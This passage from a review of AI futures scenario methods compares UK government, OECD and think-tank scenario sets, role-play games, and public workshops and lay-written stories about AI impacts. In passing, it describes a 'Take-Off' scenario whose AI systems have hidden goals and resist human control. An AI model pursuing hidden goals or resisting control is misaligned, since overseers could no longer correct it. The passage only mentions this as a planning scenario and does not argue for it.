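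The consistency checks were also a matter of opinion, and judgements about pairs can conflict when combined. The experts judged that high capability fits best with controlled access and with weak safety, but that weak safety fits best with open access. Each judgement is reasonable, yet together they don't settle whether a world with powerful, tightly controlled and unsafe AI is coherent, because that question involves three axes at once.

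The vote then favoured contrast over coherence. The experts thought low capability went best with open access and weak safety, yet "AI Disappoints" has controlled access and fairly good safety. They also thought high capability went best with controlled access, weak safety and little cooperation, but none of the five scenarios has all four features. Favouring contrast may well be the right choice for a set meant to stretch people's thinking, but it means these five are not necessarily the most coherent of the 32.

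### Why the 2023 set has no benign scenario

GO-Science intended all five scenarios to describe serious trouble. The scenarios include no new action by the British government, and most of the experts the team consulted believed that good outcomes would need such action, so the team left out any largely benign future. It described a positive vision separately, as a collection of possible benefits in areas such as science and public services, without a storyline or scores.

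GO-Science told readers that a better future was still plausible and that it was implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030. But those caveats are easy to forget when all five scenarios are troubled. Readers may conclude that AI will probably go badly, even though the share of bad scenarios reflects only how the team chose them.

The same problem affects one of GO-Science's own findings. It recommends stronger international collaboration, citing "a consistent theme of the scenarios" that problems are harder to manage when countries don't act together. But no scenario in the set scores above 3 for cooperation. The theme is consistent because the builders picked only worlds with weak or middling cooperation, leaving no highly cooperative world to compare them with. Collaboration may still be a good idea, but the argument for it has to come from the evidence that went into the scenarios,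 not the scenarios themselves. Similarly, five bad futures without government action can't show that action is necessary, because the builders chose them partly on the belief that it is.

None of the five scenarios lets an official test ways to share out the gains from AI that works well and that people trust. The members of the public who later gave their views on the set also had only these five scenarios to react to.

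### The 2026 update

When the Government Office for Science replaced its 2023 scenarios in June 2026, it again assumed no policy response from the British government, but it added a scenario called "Augmented Growth" to balance risks and opportunities. In that scenario, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, allied countries agree on safety standards, many new jobs appear and the economy booms. The assumption of no intervention therefore did not require all five of the 2023 scenarios to be troubled, and leaving out good ones was a separate choice.

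The team now uses six uncertainties, because it separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it. That was sensible, since a firm can use AI everywhere and keep all its staff. Six axes give 64 combinations with two extremes each, and 15,625 on the five-point scales the team used. The methodology chapter mentions expert workshops and peer review, but gives numbers for the elimination and the vote only for 2023. Four of the five scenarios are revised from earlier ones. Some have more neutral names, as the worksheet advises. "AI Disappoints" is now "Slow Burn", and "AI 'Wild West'" is now "Open Frontier".

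The ends of each scoring scale are relative to the present and to what could plausibly happen by 2030, so a 1 for capability still means systems much more capable than those of early 2026, and a 1 for adoption still means that AI is in wide use. The scores are also less precise than they look. For example, "Slow Burn" scores 3 for access in its own narrative but 2 in the annex that compares it with its predecessor.

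The scenarios follow three trajectories of AI capability:

| Capability by 2030 | Scenarios | Main contrast |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Whether defences contain most harms, or open systems spread both opportunity and misuse |
| AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Whether AI mostly helps workers or replaces them |
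| AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | None |

This arrangement is the update's best feature because two scenarios share nearly the same technology, so a reader can see how much of the difference between them comes from laws, markets and employers. The third trajectory lacks such a comparison. "Take-Off" combines very capable AI with restricted access, weak security and no real cooperation, a combination missing from the 2023 set. But its AI systems also have hidden goals and resist human control, so a reader can't tell which problems come from fast progress and which from the failure to control the systems. A sixth scenario, with equally capable AI that people do control, would help separate the two.

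Users can narrow a set further. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning and kept only the three in which AI becomes highly capable, reasoning that the question for health care is how to use advanced AI rather than whether it will exist. This made the exercise easier to manage, but a health service that tests its plans only against these three won't find out what happens if it reorganises around AI that then falls short.

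### Ordering scenarios by speed

Hobbs and colleagues at the OECD used a simpler design in February 2026. Their four scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves by 2030: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They rate AI in each scenario on nine abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity and physical manipulation, using a scale where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

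Nine indicators with five levels each would allow almost two million combinations. Hobbs and colleagues avoid considering them all by assuming that the abilities keep improving at about their present relative rates. Each scenario has two variants that relax this assumption. In the scenario where progress stalls, for instance, developers might still produce "AI as a Narrow Tool", which is better at solving problems in fields such as coding and mathematics, or "Simple AI Agents", which are better at monitoring their own work.

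They also give reasons for and against each scenario's plausibility, a good practice that the British sets lack. Historical comparisons help too. For example, the speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off near 500 knots because of the sound barrier and increasing drag.

Since the design has essentially one dimension, readers can easily check where the world stands on it and quickly see when the design goes out of date. To illustrate "Progress Stalls", Hobbs and colleagues assumed that the length of tasks AI could complete would level off at double the length at the time, or about four hours for software work. By METR's measure, leading systems had reached about 12 hours in the month the paper came out.

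The weakness of the design is that it puts worlds with very different politics in the same scenario. According to Hobbs and colleagues, progress could stall because investors leave, because a cautious public resists AI, because of government policy, or because the technology reaches its limits while money and enthusiasm remain high. A finance ministry would want a different plan for each of these.

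### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five scenarios in July 2025. It built them by morphological analysis, on a larger scale than the British ones. CFG started with 25 parameters and kept nine that it considered important for decisions and reasonably independent. It dropped public backlash, for instance, because it saw this as a cause of parameters already on the list, and job losses because it saw them as a consequence.

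Each of the nine became a yes-or-no question, often with a precise threshold. Can AI agents make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster? Has anyone publicly released a model trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations? Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one? People can check the answers later, which is much harder to do with a rating such as 4 for safety.

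Nine such questions have 512 possible sets of answers. CFG explains four rules for removing some of them. Two of the rules involve automated AI research and together allow 5 of the 8 combinations of answers to the three questions they cover. A third rule allows 7 of the 8 combinations for another three questions, and the fourth allows 3 of the 4 combinations for two more. No rule restricts the ninth question. Applied literally, the rules leave 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 worlds. The team then made a proportionally larger cut, to about ten storylines, by discussing which differences mattered.

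One of the rules concerns relevance rather than consistency. CFG left out worlds where powerful models are freely available and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely", but because scenarios with misuse are more useful to policymakers. It's good that CFG says this openly, but the omission has the same effect as the missing benign scenario in the British set. Readers who see open models only in scenarios that end in harm may conclude that openness causes harm, when the builders had removed the other cases in advance.

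Twenty outside experts, none of them directly from industry, then commented on drafts over several months. CFG's team had assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in open conflict, but some experts thought a long standoff was more plausible, so the team kept both endings. The final scenarios are "The Plateau", "Big AI", "Diplomacy", "Arms Race" and "Take-off". They run year by year, and some share an opening until a particular event separates them, so a reader can see when a decision would have mattered.

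The British, OECD and CFG sets have a lot in common, including a scenario where progress slows and one where it speeds up sharply. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, because the groups that built the sets overlap, as is natural in a small field. Hamish Hobbs, the lead author of the OECD paper, also advised CFG and the British team in 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks at Cambridge, contributed to the same two projects. CFG also cites the 2023 British set to support its choice of method. The OECD notes that its paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as well.

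### Letting players produce the trajectory

In all these designs, builders decide what the future looks like and then explain how the world got there. In role-play, participants instead take opposing parts, such as rival companies and governments, and their moves determine how events unfold and what future results.

*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) reviews ways of studying AI futures, from novels to expert surveys, and concludes that realistic role-plays based on data get too little attention. This conclusion led directly to *Intelligence Rising*, a role-play game about the development of advanced AI.

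In a hypothetical session, a government player proposes safety tests for all new AI systems. The player who runs the leading company agrees because the tests will delay competitors. A rival responds by moving its work abroad, and the government restricts exports of computer chips to stop it. The players' decisions have led to little international cooperation, whereas the British team had to enter that condition as a score at the start. The players have also learned how it could come about even though nobody wanted it.

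Avin acknowledges that a role-play depends heavily on the participants' knowledge and the facilitator's skill, and that gaps in the group's knowledge can slow the conversation or send it off course. A single session also produces only one path. If it ends in an arms race, the cause might be the situation, the rules or one aggressive player, and only repeated games with different people could show which. In the survey, Avin argues for the approach but doesn't compare its results with those of other methods. Avin also co-wrote the paper that describes how *Intelligence Rising* was developed.

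### One future, seen through each design

A good way to compare these designs is to check whether each includes a future in which AI is extremely capable by 2030 but few organisations use it, because they can't get insurance for it, the law is unclear, or their customers object. This future would matter to a government counting on AI to raise productivity.

A two-by-two set with capability and use as its axes includes this future as one of its four scenarios. With any other axes, such as the college's, it appears only if the writer happens to think of it. The method typically makes one contrast very easy to see and remember, but makes others easier to overlook.

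The 2023 British set includes a scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", that scores 5 for capability and 2 for use. Checking combinations systematically is useful because many people would not have thought to write about this one. The 2026 set has no such scenario, because its builders generally assumed that more capable AI leads to more adoption. They list this assumption among the set's limitations and accept that it could be wrong, but someone who reads only the five stories will not see the alternative.

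The OECD scenarios can't directly show a future in which customers refuse to buy AI. They make the pace of technical progress easy to follow, but treat adoption as one of many things that might affect that pace. CFG treated fast uptake as a consequence of other parameters and removed it from its parameter list, so its design is better at showing turning points in the race between companies and countries than at showing weak demand. In a role-play, this future could emerge if someone played an insurer or a hospital manager, but it probably wouldn't if the only parts were for AI companies and governments.

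## Lay participants as judges of expert scenarios

Specialists wrote the British, OECD and CFG scenarios. Lay people usually take part later, if at all, when organisers show them the scenarios and ask which seem believable and which worry them. Their answers can become research findings, but their value depends heavily on how the organisers chose the participants and what they gave them to read.

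### Four levels of participation

Projects differ in how much say they give participants. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) use four levels from a 2023 study of participation in AI design. At the *consult* level, participants rank or comment on fixed material. At the *include* level, they can also change it. At the *collaborate* level, they help create the scenarios, but the researchers keep more authority. At the *own* level, they are at least equal partners in designing the process and have authority over the outcome.

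Suppose a city wants scenarios about AI on its buses. It consults passengers if it asks them to rate the plausibility of four finished scenarios, and includes them if they can get a scenario rewritten. It collaborates with them if they help write the scenarios but the transport department picks the final four. Passengers own the process if they can decide that the real problem is fares and drop the AI buses.

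Barnett and colleagues searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computing researchers, for papers from 2015 to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore the effects of new technologies. Of 555 records, 59 papers qualified. Twenty-one were mainly about AI, and all but one of those came out in 2022 or later. In three of the 59, the researchers wrote and judged the scenarios alone. The other 56 break down as follows:

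| Level | Papers | Experts wrote the scenarios | Non-experts wrote them | Both wrote them | Language models wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | 21 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Include | 13 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Collaborate | 17 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Own | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Consulting was the most common level, and experts wrote nearly all the scenarios for it. But the people consulted weren't always lay people. One paper, for example, asked AI researchers about their ethical concerns. In 14 of the 21 consultations, different people wrote and judged the scenarios. The judges were non-experts in nine of those 14, so lay people judged someone else's scenarios in fewer than half of the consultations.

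The levels are also less distinct than the table suggests. By definition, researchers create the original material at the "include" level, but non-experts alone wrote the scenarios in two of the 13 papers at that level. Another team could reasonably have placed some papers at a higher or lower level. The search also left out futures journals and government reports, where many AI scenarios appear.

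### Thirty-two people and five troubled futures

GO-Science hired the research company Thinks to consult the public about its 2023 scenarios. Thinks brought together 32 people in three locations, with a mix of backgrounds and opinions about AI, and each person attended two workshops.

The first workshop was face to face. Facilitators explored what participants already knew about AI, then asked them to weigh up safety, capability, use and constraints. The organisers had widened "constraints" to include laws and regulations, which the scenarios left out, so that participants could discuss them. Participants then read summaries of the five scenarios, discussed the risks, opportunities and plausibility of each, and revisited their priorities. Facilitators told them at the start, and reminded them later, that the scenarios were deliberately gloomy. In the second workshop, held online, participants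 reviewed the researchers' analysis of the first and discussed who should do what about the risks.

| Scenario | How plausible participants found it | What worried them |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Largely plausible, and some thought it was already starting | Accidents, and misuse of powerful AI that anyone can get |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Inevitable, including the public backlash, though a few saw only teething problems | Job losses, with the gains going to business owners and AI developers |
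| AI "Wild West" | Somewhat plausible if the government regulates badly | Sophisticated fraud that is hard to police |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Mixed, though some found it quite plausible given the pace of change | Loss of human autonomy, and AI that gets round security |
| AI Disappoints | Divided between those who remembered past hype and those who expected society to keep pushing AI forward | Wasted resources |

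These judgements of plausibility combine views about the technology with views about government policy. Every scenario assumed that the British government would do nothing new, and participants thought the "Wild West" scenario depended on poor regulation. Someone who called a scenario implausible might have doubted the technology, or might only have doubted that the government would fail to act. Experts disagreed too. Some told GO-Science that the outcomes in "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" were implausible by 2030, while others thought the scenario plausible enough to plan for.

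Participants agreed that safety mattered most, but the definitions they worked with made that answer easy. The organisers described a safer system as one less likely to make mistakes or be misused, and a more capable one as more accurate and needing less human oversight. Safety defined this way has no obvious downside and includes part of what makes AI useful. The organisers could have learned more by asking how long people would wait for a better cancer test in return for a given reduction in risk. Some participants raised the trade-off themselves and said they would accept less capable AI.

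Participants also found risks easier to grasp than opportunities. This fits the imagination gap, the finding that people describe bad AI futures vividly and good ones only in outline. GO-Science says its risk-focused scenarios probably contributed, but notes that participants had voiced more concern than excitement before seeing any of them. When participants named benefits, they often repeated examples from the handouts, such as better medicine, or more free time because AI does the shopping.

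Participants liked the scenario "AI Disappoints" best, in which investors lose interest because the technology falls short. One participant said that in this future "society is still here, and jobs are still here". Officials who assume that the public wants the most capable AI might find this interesting in Davis's sense, because something that looks like failure turns out to be welcome. But the set included no benign scenario, so participants could show only that they preferred slow AI to dangerous AI. Some wanted to relax the constraints in "AI Disappoints" a little to get more out of the technology.

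### Forty-five people and six areas of life

The research company Ipsos ran a longer exercise for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) describes five online workshops over four weeks, in which 45 people spent about 13.5 hours discussing AI in six areas: the home, leisure, transport, education, healthcare and work. Ipsos wanted to know what skills people would need in each area in two, five and ten years.

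For each area, participants received a card summarising how AI is used there and a sketch of an invented person, rather than a finished scenario. The healthcare sketch described Brian, a 75-year-old trying to get a doctor's appointment through an online system with no option to speak to anyone. Ipsos then turned each discussion into a draft scenario. As Seaman, Douglas and Radukic (2026) explain in a companion report, 105 people, mostly employers and employees in the relevant industries, reviewed and refined the drafts.

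In the healthcare discussion, participants' expectations changed with the time horizon. They expected better diagnosis and more health apps within two years. Within five, they expected AI to book appointments and speed up drug development, but feared that family doctors who relied on it would lose their diagnostic skills. Within ten, they imagined robots performing surgery and serving meals, and a few pictured hospitals with almost no human staff. Others doubted that the National Health Service could adopt the technology as fast as it arrived. Participants generally favoured AI in healthcare as long as it came with human control, human contact, equal access and privacy.

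Across the six areas, most participants didn't expect to need more skills to use AI in the next ten years, because they thought the products would keep getting easier to use. They wanted to know when AI was involved, to be able to switch it off, and to have rules that protected them. They generally thought companies should label AI-made content rather than leave the public to spot it.

Ipsos still had to produce scenarios about skills. Seaman and colleagues acknowledge that participants often struggled to name future skills, or to believe they would need any, so the researchers sometimes inferred which skills would be needed. In the healthcare discussion, participants thought patients would need much the same skills as now, but in the resulting "public scenario", patients might need digital literacy skills for AI-driven apps. That may well be right, but it is the researchers' view more than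 the participants'.

In the last workshop, groups had an imaginary £100 to spend on ten policies. Ipsos had drafted the list from earlier discussions, and participants could amend it. The two cheapest items, at £18 each, were a new AI regulator and a wider remit for the existing AI Safety Institute, so a group with £18 left could choose only between those two. Participants had asked for regulation throughout the dialogue, so the prices didn't create that wish, but they make the exercise a poor measure of how strong it was.

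Ipsos did this work in 2024 and the reports came out in January 2026, so most of the two-year horizon had passed before outsiders could read participants' expectations for it.

### Where the survey and the experts disagreed

The same project included a public survey and a study of expert opinion, also published under the title *AI Skills for Life and Work*. Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic (2026) surveyed a random sample of 1,189 adults in early 2024. Only 28% of those who had heard of AI felt confident using it in daily life, whereas most dialogue participants thought AI tools were easy to use. Seaman and colleagues give the survey figure as 21%, but that is the share of workers who felt confident using AI at work, so the contrast looks larger than it was.

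Chance is an unlikely explanation. If 28% of adults were confident and Ipsos had drawn 45 adults at random, the probability that most of them would be confident is about one in a thousand.

Wording probably explains much of the difference. Nearly half of the survey respondents said they were neither confident nor unconfident, and only 21% said they were unconfident. Confidence also depended on the task. Among people who considered each skill important, 40% were confident about communicating with AI, but only 15% were confident about keeping their information private while using it. Seaman and colleagues suggest that dialogue participants took "skills" to mean getting the result they wanted from a product, which is close to the task survey respondents felt most confident about. Recruitment may have mattered too, since people who struggle with technology are probably less likely to sign up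 for five Zoom workshops.

Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth (2026) also interviewed 22 AI specialists, who were less relaxed than the dialogue participants and broadly judged the British public's understanding of AI to be low. They didn't think everyone needed technical knowledge, and one pointed out that people can drive without knowing how an engine works. But they wanted people to understand that AI systems produce their answers statistically, from data. Some agreed with the dialogue participants that the tools were getting easier to use, but this worried them because users who understand little about a tool may not question its answers. Participants in the industry workshops didn't share the public's confidence either, partly because they worried about business secrets and customer data.

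In their summary of the whole project, Bellamy, Douglas and colleagues (2026) attribute the public's low confidence to an "iceberg effect", in which a general fear and distrust of AI underlies people's worries about particular risks. The dialogue only partly supports this, because its participants often distrusted companies with their data but still felt able to use the products.

The public and the experts were to some extent answering different questions, so both can be right. Participants said they could operate AI products, while experts said people didn't understand the products well enough to use them wisely. A ministry that read only the dialogue might cancel a training programme that the survey gives good reason to keep.

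### What 45 people can show

Suppose 5% of adults worry that automated booking systems will shut out deaf patients. Each randomly drawn adult has a 95% chance of not having this worry, so the chance that it appears at least once among 45 people is

1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90, or 90%.

A worry that 5% of adults hold has an 81% chance of appearing among 32 people, the number in the Thinks workshops. A worry that only 1% hold has a 36% chance of appearing among 45. A group of this size will therefore pick up most views that a reasonable number of people hold, but can easily miss rare ones.

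Measuring how common a view is takes many more people. For a share near one half, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n), where n is the number of people. That gives about 15 percentage points for 45 people, 17 for 32, and 3 for a survey of 1,189. If 25 of the 45 participants wanted a new regulator, Ipsos could accurately report that most of them did, but support among all adults could be anywhere from about 41% to 70%.

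Both calculations assume that participants were drawn at random, but Ipsos used a recruitment agency and Thinks looked for a mix of people. Deliberate recruitment can bring in minority views that a random draw would miss, if the recruiters know whom to look for. Neither deliberate recruitment nor adding more participants helps to capture views found mainly among people who never join such studies.

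Participants also have to say what they think. If only half of those who have the worry about deaf patients mention it, the chance that it comes up among 45 people falls from 90% to 68%. And because participants influence one another, a workshop of 45 doesn't supply 45 independent opinions.

Small groups are best at finding views and reasons that the organisers hadn't thought of. In the healthcare discussion, a few people worried that scanners able to detect a wide range of illnesses would make patients more anxious and so increase demand for treatment. A survey writer could easily have left that out. One mention is enough to justify including the worry in a scenario, and a survey can then measure how many people share it.

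Seaman and colleagues explain that words such as "most" and "a few" show how often participants expressed a view. This is normal in qualitative research, but someone summarising the report can easily turn "most participants" into "most people". GO-Science guards against this by repeatedly writing "members of the public we spoke to".

### How briefing materials steer judgement

Participants who know little about a subject depend on the organisers for much of what they discuss. Thinks gave its participants five troubled futures, whereas the Ipsos cards mostly described benefits. The healthcare card described AI as having "the potential to revolutionize healthcare", and the work card compared it to "a super-efficient assistant". The invented people were less uniformly positive about AI. For example, 32-year-old Rajiv worries about privacy and uses AI mainly because it comes built into his devices.

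The Thinks participants were more fearful and the Ipsos participants more accepting, as one would expect if the materials influenced them. But Thinks asked about risks and plausibility while Ipsos asked about skills, and the participants were different people, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the materials had an effect.

The definition of AI can also influence people's judgments. Ipsos's examples of AI included smart speakers and predictive text, which surprised some participants, and the AI that people reported using at home included robot vacuum cleaners and automatic cat litter boxes. Someone thinking of these examples may reasonably conclude that using AI takes no special skill, but might still be unable to tell whether a chatbot's medical advice was wrong.

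Organisers could test the effect of their materials by randomly giving half the participants cards about benefits and the other half cards about risks. With 45 people in total, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about 29 points, so only a very large effect could be detected reliably. With 200 people in each half, the margin would fall to about 10 points. Cheaper precautions also help. Thinks explored participants' views before showing them the scenarios, so GO-Science knows that the concern came before the scenarios. Ipsos printed its cards in an appendix, so readers can judge their slant.

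### Whether consultation makes futures work democratic

Some advocates of public workshops see them as a way to make decisions about the future more democratic. Barendregt, Bendor and van Eekelen (2024) argue in *Public participation in futuring* that inviting the public isn't enough. They reviewed 85 journal articles on projects that involved the public in exploring the future, and placed the projects on Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of participation", which ranks projects by how much power citizens have over decisions.

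Of the 85 projects, 16 reached the top part of the ladder, which Arnstein calls citizen power, but only five reached the ladder's top two rungs. Another 44 were what she calls tokenism, meaning that participants had a voice but no assurance that anyone would act on it. The other 25 didn't fit the ladder. Participants rarely had control in Barnett's review either, where only five of 59 papers let them own the process, though the two reviews cover different fields and use different scales.

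Barendregt and colleagues found that many projects involved the public only in the middle stages, after the organisers had set the goals and before experts assessed the results. In one project, residents and policymakers played an equal part in the discussions, but only the local council could take the ideas forward. The Ipsos dialogue had a similar structure, in that participants could question the choice of themes, but the researchers had proposed them, and people from industry refined the scenarios afterwards. In the Austrian town of Korneuburg, citizens started the process themselves by persuading the municipal government to draw up a mission statement for urban planning, and they kept considerable control through a steering committee with voting rights.

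Barendregt and colleagues also make many of the points needed for a reply. They acknowledge that Arnstein's ladder is simple and was designed for planning and policy, so it suits research and education projects badly. Some of the 25 projects that didn't fit the ladder may have helped participants in ways it doesn't capture, though others may have given them no real say. Greater control also means more unpaid work for participants, which can put them off. They quote the design scholar Ann Light, who accepts that a workshop rarely transforms anything but says that it "can start" a transformation.

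Handing over power to the 32 people in the Thinks workshops would also have been less democratic than leaving national AI policy to ministers whom voters can remove. Nobody elected those 32, and the other 67 million or so people in Britain had no say in choosing them. Korneuburg's arrangement makes more sense for a town, where participants live with the results and their neighbours can complain to them directly.

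The criticism is therefore strongest against organisers who claim to have democratised something, and much weaker against those who consult people to find out what the experts have missed. That kind of consultation is worthwhile even if participants have no power over the outcome, but people who give up 13 hours can fairly expect to learn what happened to their advice. Organisers could publish each main request alongside what they changed in response, or why they changed nothing.

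## Lay and community participants as authors of scenarios

Lay people can also write scenarios. In one design, many people write alone in an online survey, so their stories don't influence each other. In the other, a smaller group works together, often over several sessions, and may be able to change the question.

### Stories about the future of news

Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked people in the European Union to write a story of about 300 words on how generative AI might harm the news environment in five years. Each story needed a setting in the participant's own society, characters with motives, and a plot that led to some impact. Participants also had to draw on their own experience. The researchers gave them some background on the technology and promised a £2 bonus for the best tenth of the stories.

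The team used Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants, to recruit 52 people for each of three groups: news consumers, content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and technology developers. Only the news consumers were strictly lay participants. People in an earlier trial had struggled to imagine characters in unfamiliar roles, so participants wrote about a main character who shared their role.

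To stop participants from having a chatbot write their stories, the researchers disabled pasting. They then removed 20 stories that were off topic and 17 that showed at least two of four warning signs. The signs were a high score from a program that detects AI-written text, a writing time under 20 minutes, less than two minutes spent on the instructions, and a resemblance to ChatGPT's usual stories. Someone who reads and writes quickly could show two of these signs without using a chatbot. The remaining 119 stories were mostly by white, well-educated people.

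The researchers found 50 specific impacts and grouped them into ten themes. Nearly every story described a decline in the quality of news, and writers in all three groups worried about misinformation and lost jobs. News consumers wrote more than the others about harm to people's well-being, such as addiction to AI-driven apps. The article also says technology developers raised security problems, but its table attributes one of the two security impacts to news consumers and illustrates the theme with a news consumer's story about a hacked radio station.

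The stories often explained why someone would do something harmful. In one, a journalist has to choose between using an unreliable AI tool and doing slower research himself. The story shows how time pressure produces inaccurate news, a cause that a list of risks might leave out and that an editor could address.

### Good and bad futures with chatbots

In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) let participants in the United States choose whether to write about desirable or undesirable effects of personal chatbots, and required them to explain why those effects mattered to them. The team recruited 135 people and removed 15 who had written about something else. It then contacted 16 whose stories looked machine-written, and 14 of them withdrew, leaving 106 stories. Some stories described more than one kind of impact.

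| | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| For individuals | 47 stories | 40 stories |
| For society | 5 stories | 26 stories |

Writers were fairly evenly split on what chatbots would do for individuals but much more pessimistic about society. Their scenarios included a chatbot that helped someone gain confidence or better balance work and home, as well as mass unemployment and the spread of false news. Kieslich and colleagues point out that people may adopt chatbots for their own benefit while nobody takes responsibility for the harm to society. They add that most writers worried less about chatbots malfunctioning than about how people would use and depend on them, which safer technology alone would not fix.

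The team also valued impacts that only one or two people mentioned. One writer thought chatbots would lead people to abandon religion, and another thought they could help people with ADHD organise their days. Researchers can use such mentions to decide whom to talk to next, such as religious groups or patients.

The researchers were less successful in explaining who wrote which kind of story. They tested nine characteristics, including age, income and interest in AI, as predictors of desirable impacts and again as predictors of undesirable ones. The only statistically significant result of the 18 was that 59% of white participants described undesirable impacts, compared with 44% of the others. With 18 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about one should be significant by chance. The researchers rightly call these results exploratory.

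### Particip-AI and the option of not building something

Mun, Jiang and colleagues replaced the story with a series of questions in *Particip-AI*. They surveyed 295 Americans, recruited in equal numbers across five ethnic categories and two age groups. Participants first listed tasks for "Tech-X", which resembled the generative AI of the time, and for "Tech-X 10", a much more capable version five to ten years away. Each then chose the task that AI would change most and described its benefits, the harm if someone misused it, and the harm if it worked badly. Next, they imagined that nobody ever developed AI for this task and described the benefits and harms of that. Finally, they said whether developers should go ahead.

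The answers are shorter and less vivid than stories, but each participant considers two contrasting futures, much like the reader of a small scenario set. For example, someone who proposes AI that plans meals has to think about what people might gain by continuing to plan their own. When asked about the benefits of not developing their application, 43% of participants mentioned human growth, such as learning skills or depending less on technology.

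Even so, 83% thought developers should go ahead with the application they had chosen. That figure overstates support for AI applications in general, because people were judging their own ideas. The best predictor of their verdict was how much harm they expected if nobody built the application. Mun and colleagues conclude that asking about non-development gives deeper insight into people's opinions. That may be true, but people who already like an idea will probably say that not building it would be harmful.

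### When language models write the stories

Later studies in the same line of research as the news stories used a language model to write the scenarios. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) prompted the model to write a story of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029, about one specific harm to the news environment. The prompts also instructed it not to propose solutions or let characters reflect on what the story means.

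Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, reused stories that GPT-4 had written. They explain that people's stories tend to mix several harms, whereas a model can write about just one, which makes it easier to ask readers about that harm. Lay participants read the stories and suggested who should do what to prevent the harm. The researchers removed duplicates and suggestions that could not become policy, which left 228 covering ten kinds of harm. Other lay participants then rated these by agreement and priority, and a language model summarised the results in one-page fact sheets for policymakers.

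This is a sensible way to get comparable answers, but it means lay people are again reading scenarios that someone else wrote. The ten harms came from the typology built on the 2023 stories, so a harm that none of those 119 writers had imagined was unlikely to enter the later study. The researchers also filtered participants' suggestions. When one participant suggested that families and friends should intervene if someone becomes addicted to AI-made content, the researchers left this out of the ranking because it wasn't a policy, although a lay person may know more about families than about regulation.

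By 2026 the method had moved closer to policy testing. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) prompts a model to rewrite a story as if a proposed measure had become law, for example a duty on news publishers to provide tools that identify AI-generated articles. Readers could compare the two versions, but the second reflects only the model's assumptions about the law's effects. If those assumptions include compliance by publishers, the law will look effective. *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) offers a guidebook for researchers and policymakers who want to add scenario methods to their risk assessments.

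A model's stories can also help people think of more ideas of their own. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), a study with 45 participants, people who worked with speculative stories named a wider range of harms and benefits than a control group. Repeating the survey with language models as respondents gave a similar pattern, but this is weak confirmation because a model's answers are poor evidence of how people would respond.

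### Writing together

Online panels miss people with few digital skills, and Kieslich and colleagues recommend face-to-face workshops to reach them. They cite a 2023 project in which Tawanna Dillahunt, Alex Jiahong Lu and Joanna Velazquez explored alternative economic futures with working-class Detroiters. The project drew on Afrofuturism, a tradition of art and fiction that imagines the future from Black perspectives. Dillahunt had earlier worked with Christina Harrington on remote workshops with young Black adults about future technology. Chris Muashekele and colleagues have used similar design methods with communities of the ovaHimba, an Indigenous people in Namibia. A review of computing papers by Barnett and colleagues lists helping marginalised groups to imagine technological futures as one of five main uses of scenarios. It cites work by Lu as a case where participants owned the process.

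The person who sets the question can influence a scenario as much as the person who writes it. Someone who is asked how AI might harm the news has to start with AI, while a Detroit resident asked about the local economy could decide that AI hardly matters and that the real issue is who owns the shops. That answer may be more useful to the community, but it is harder to compare with a list of AI risks.

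Researchers kept more control in the Global AI Dialogues, which Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags describe in *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures*. In 2024, 284 lay people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia each attended a one-day workshop on either generative AI or facial processing, which includes facial recognition. Groups of about four to seven tried out the tools, then chose one of three topics and a matching question, such as what would happen if the police adopted facial processing. They mapped direct and indirect consequences, voted on which mattered most, and used backcasting to find the measures a desirable future would need. The researchers chose the technologies and topics in advance, and teams in each country analysed the results.

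At least three-quarters of participants discussing facial processing in each country, and nearly everyone discussing generative AI, thought the technology could be part of a desirable future if it met certain conditions. More than nine in ten wanted legally binding rules. Participants in India and Germany were more critical of facial processing than those in Bolivia, Nigeria and Japan. Local partners had helped adapt the materials to each country. This made the materials more relevant locally, but it could also explain some of the difference between countries.

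Participants can also start with values instead of a technology's consequences. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop where participants first imagined desirable futures ten years ahead and discussed which values defined those futures and what part AI played. They sorted their ideas on sticky notes and developed them into themes over three sessions. But they had spent the previous day at talks and panel discussions, so some of the ideas probably came from the speakers.

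### Three difficulties in workshops about AI agents

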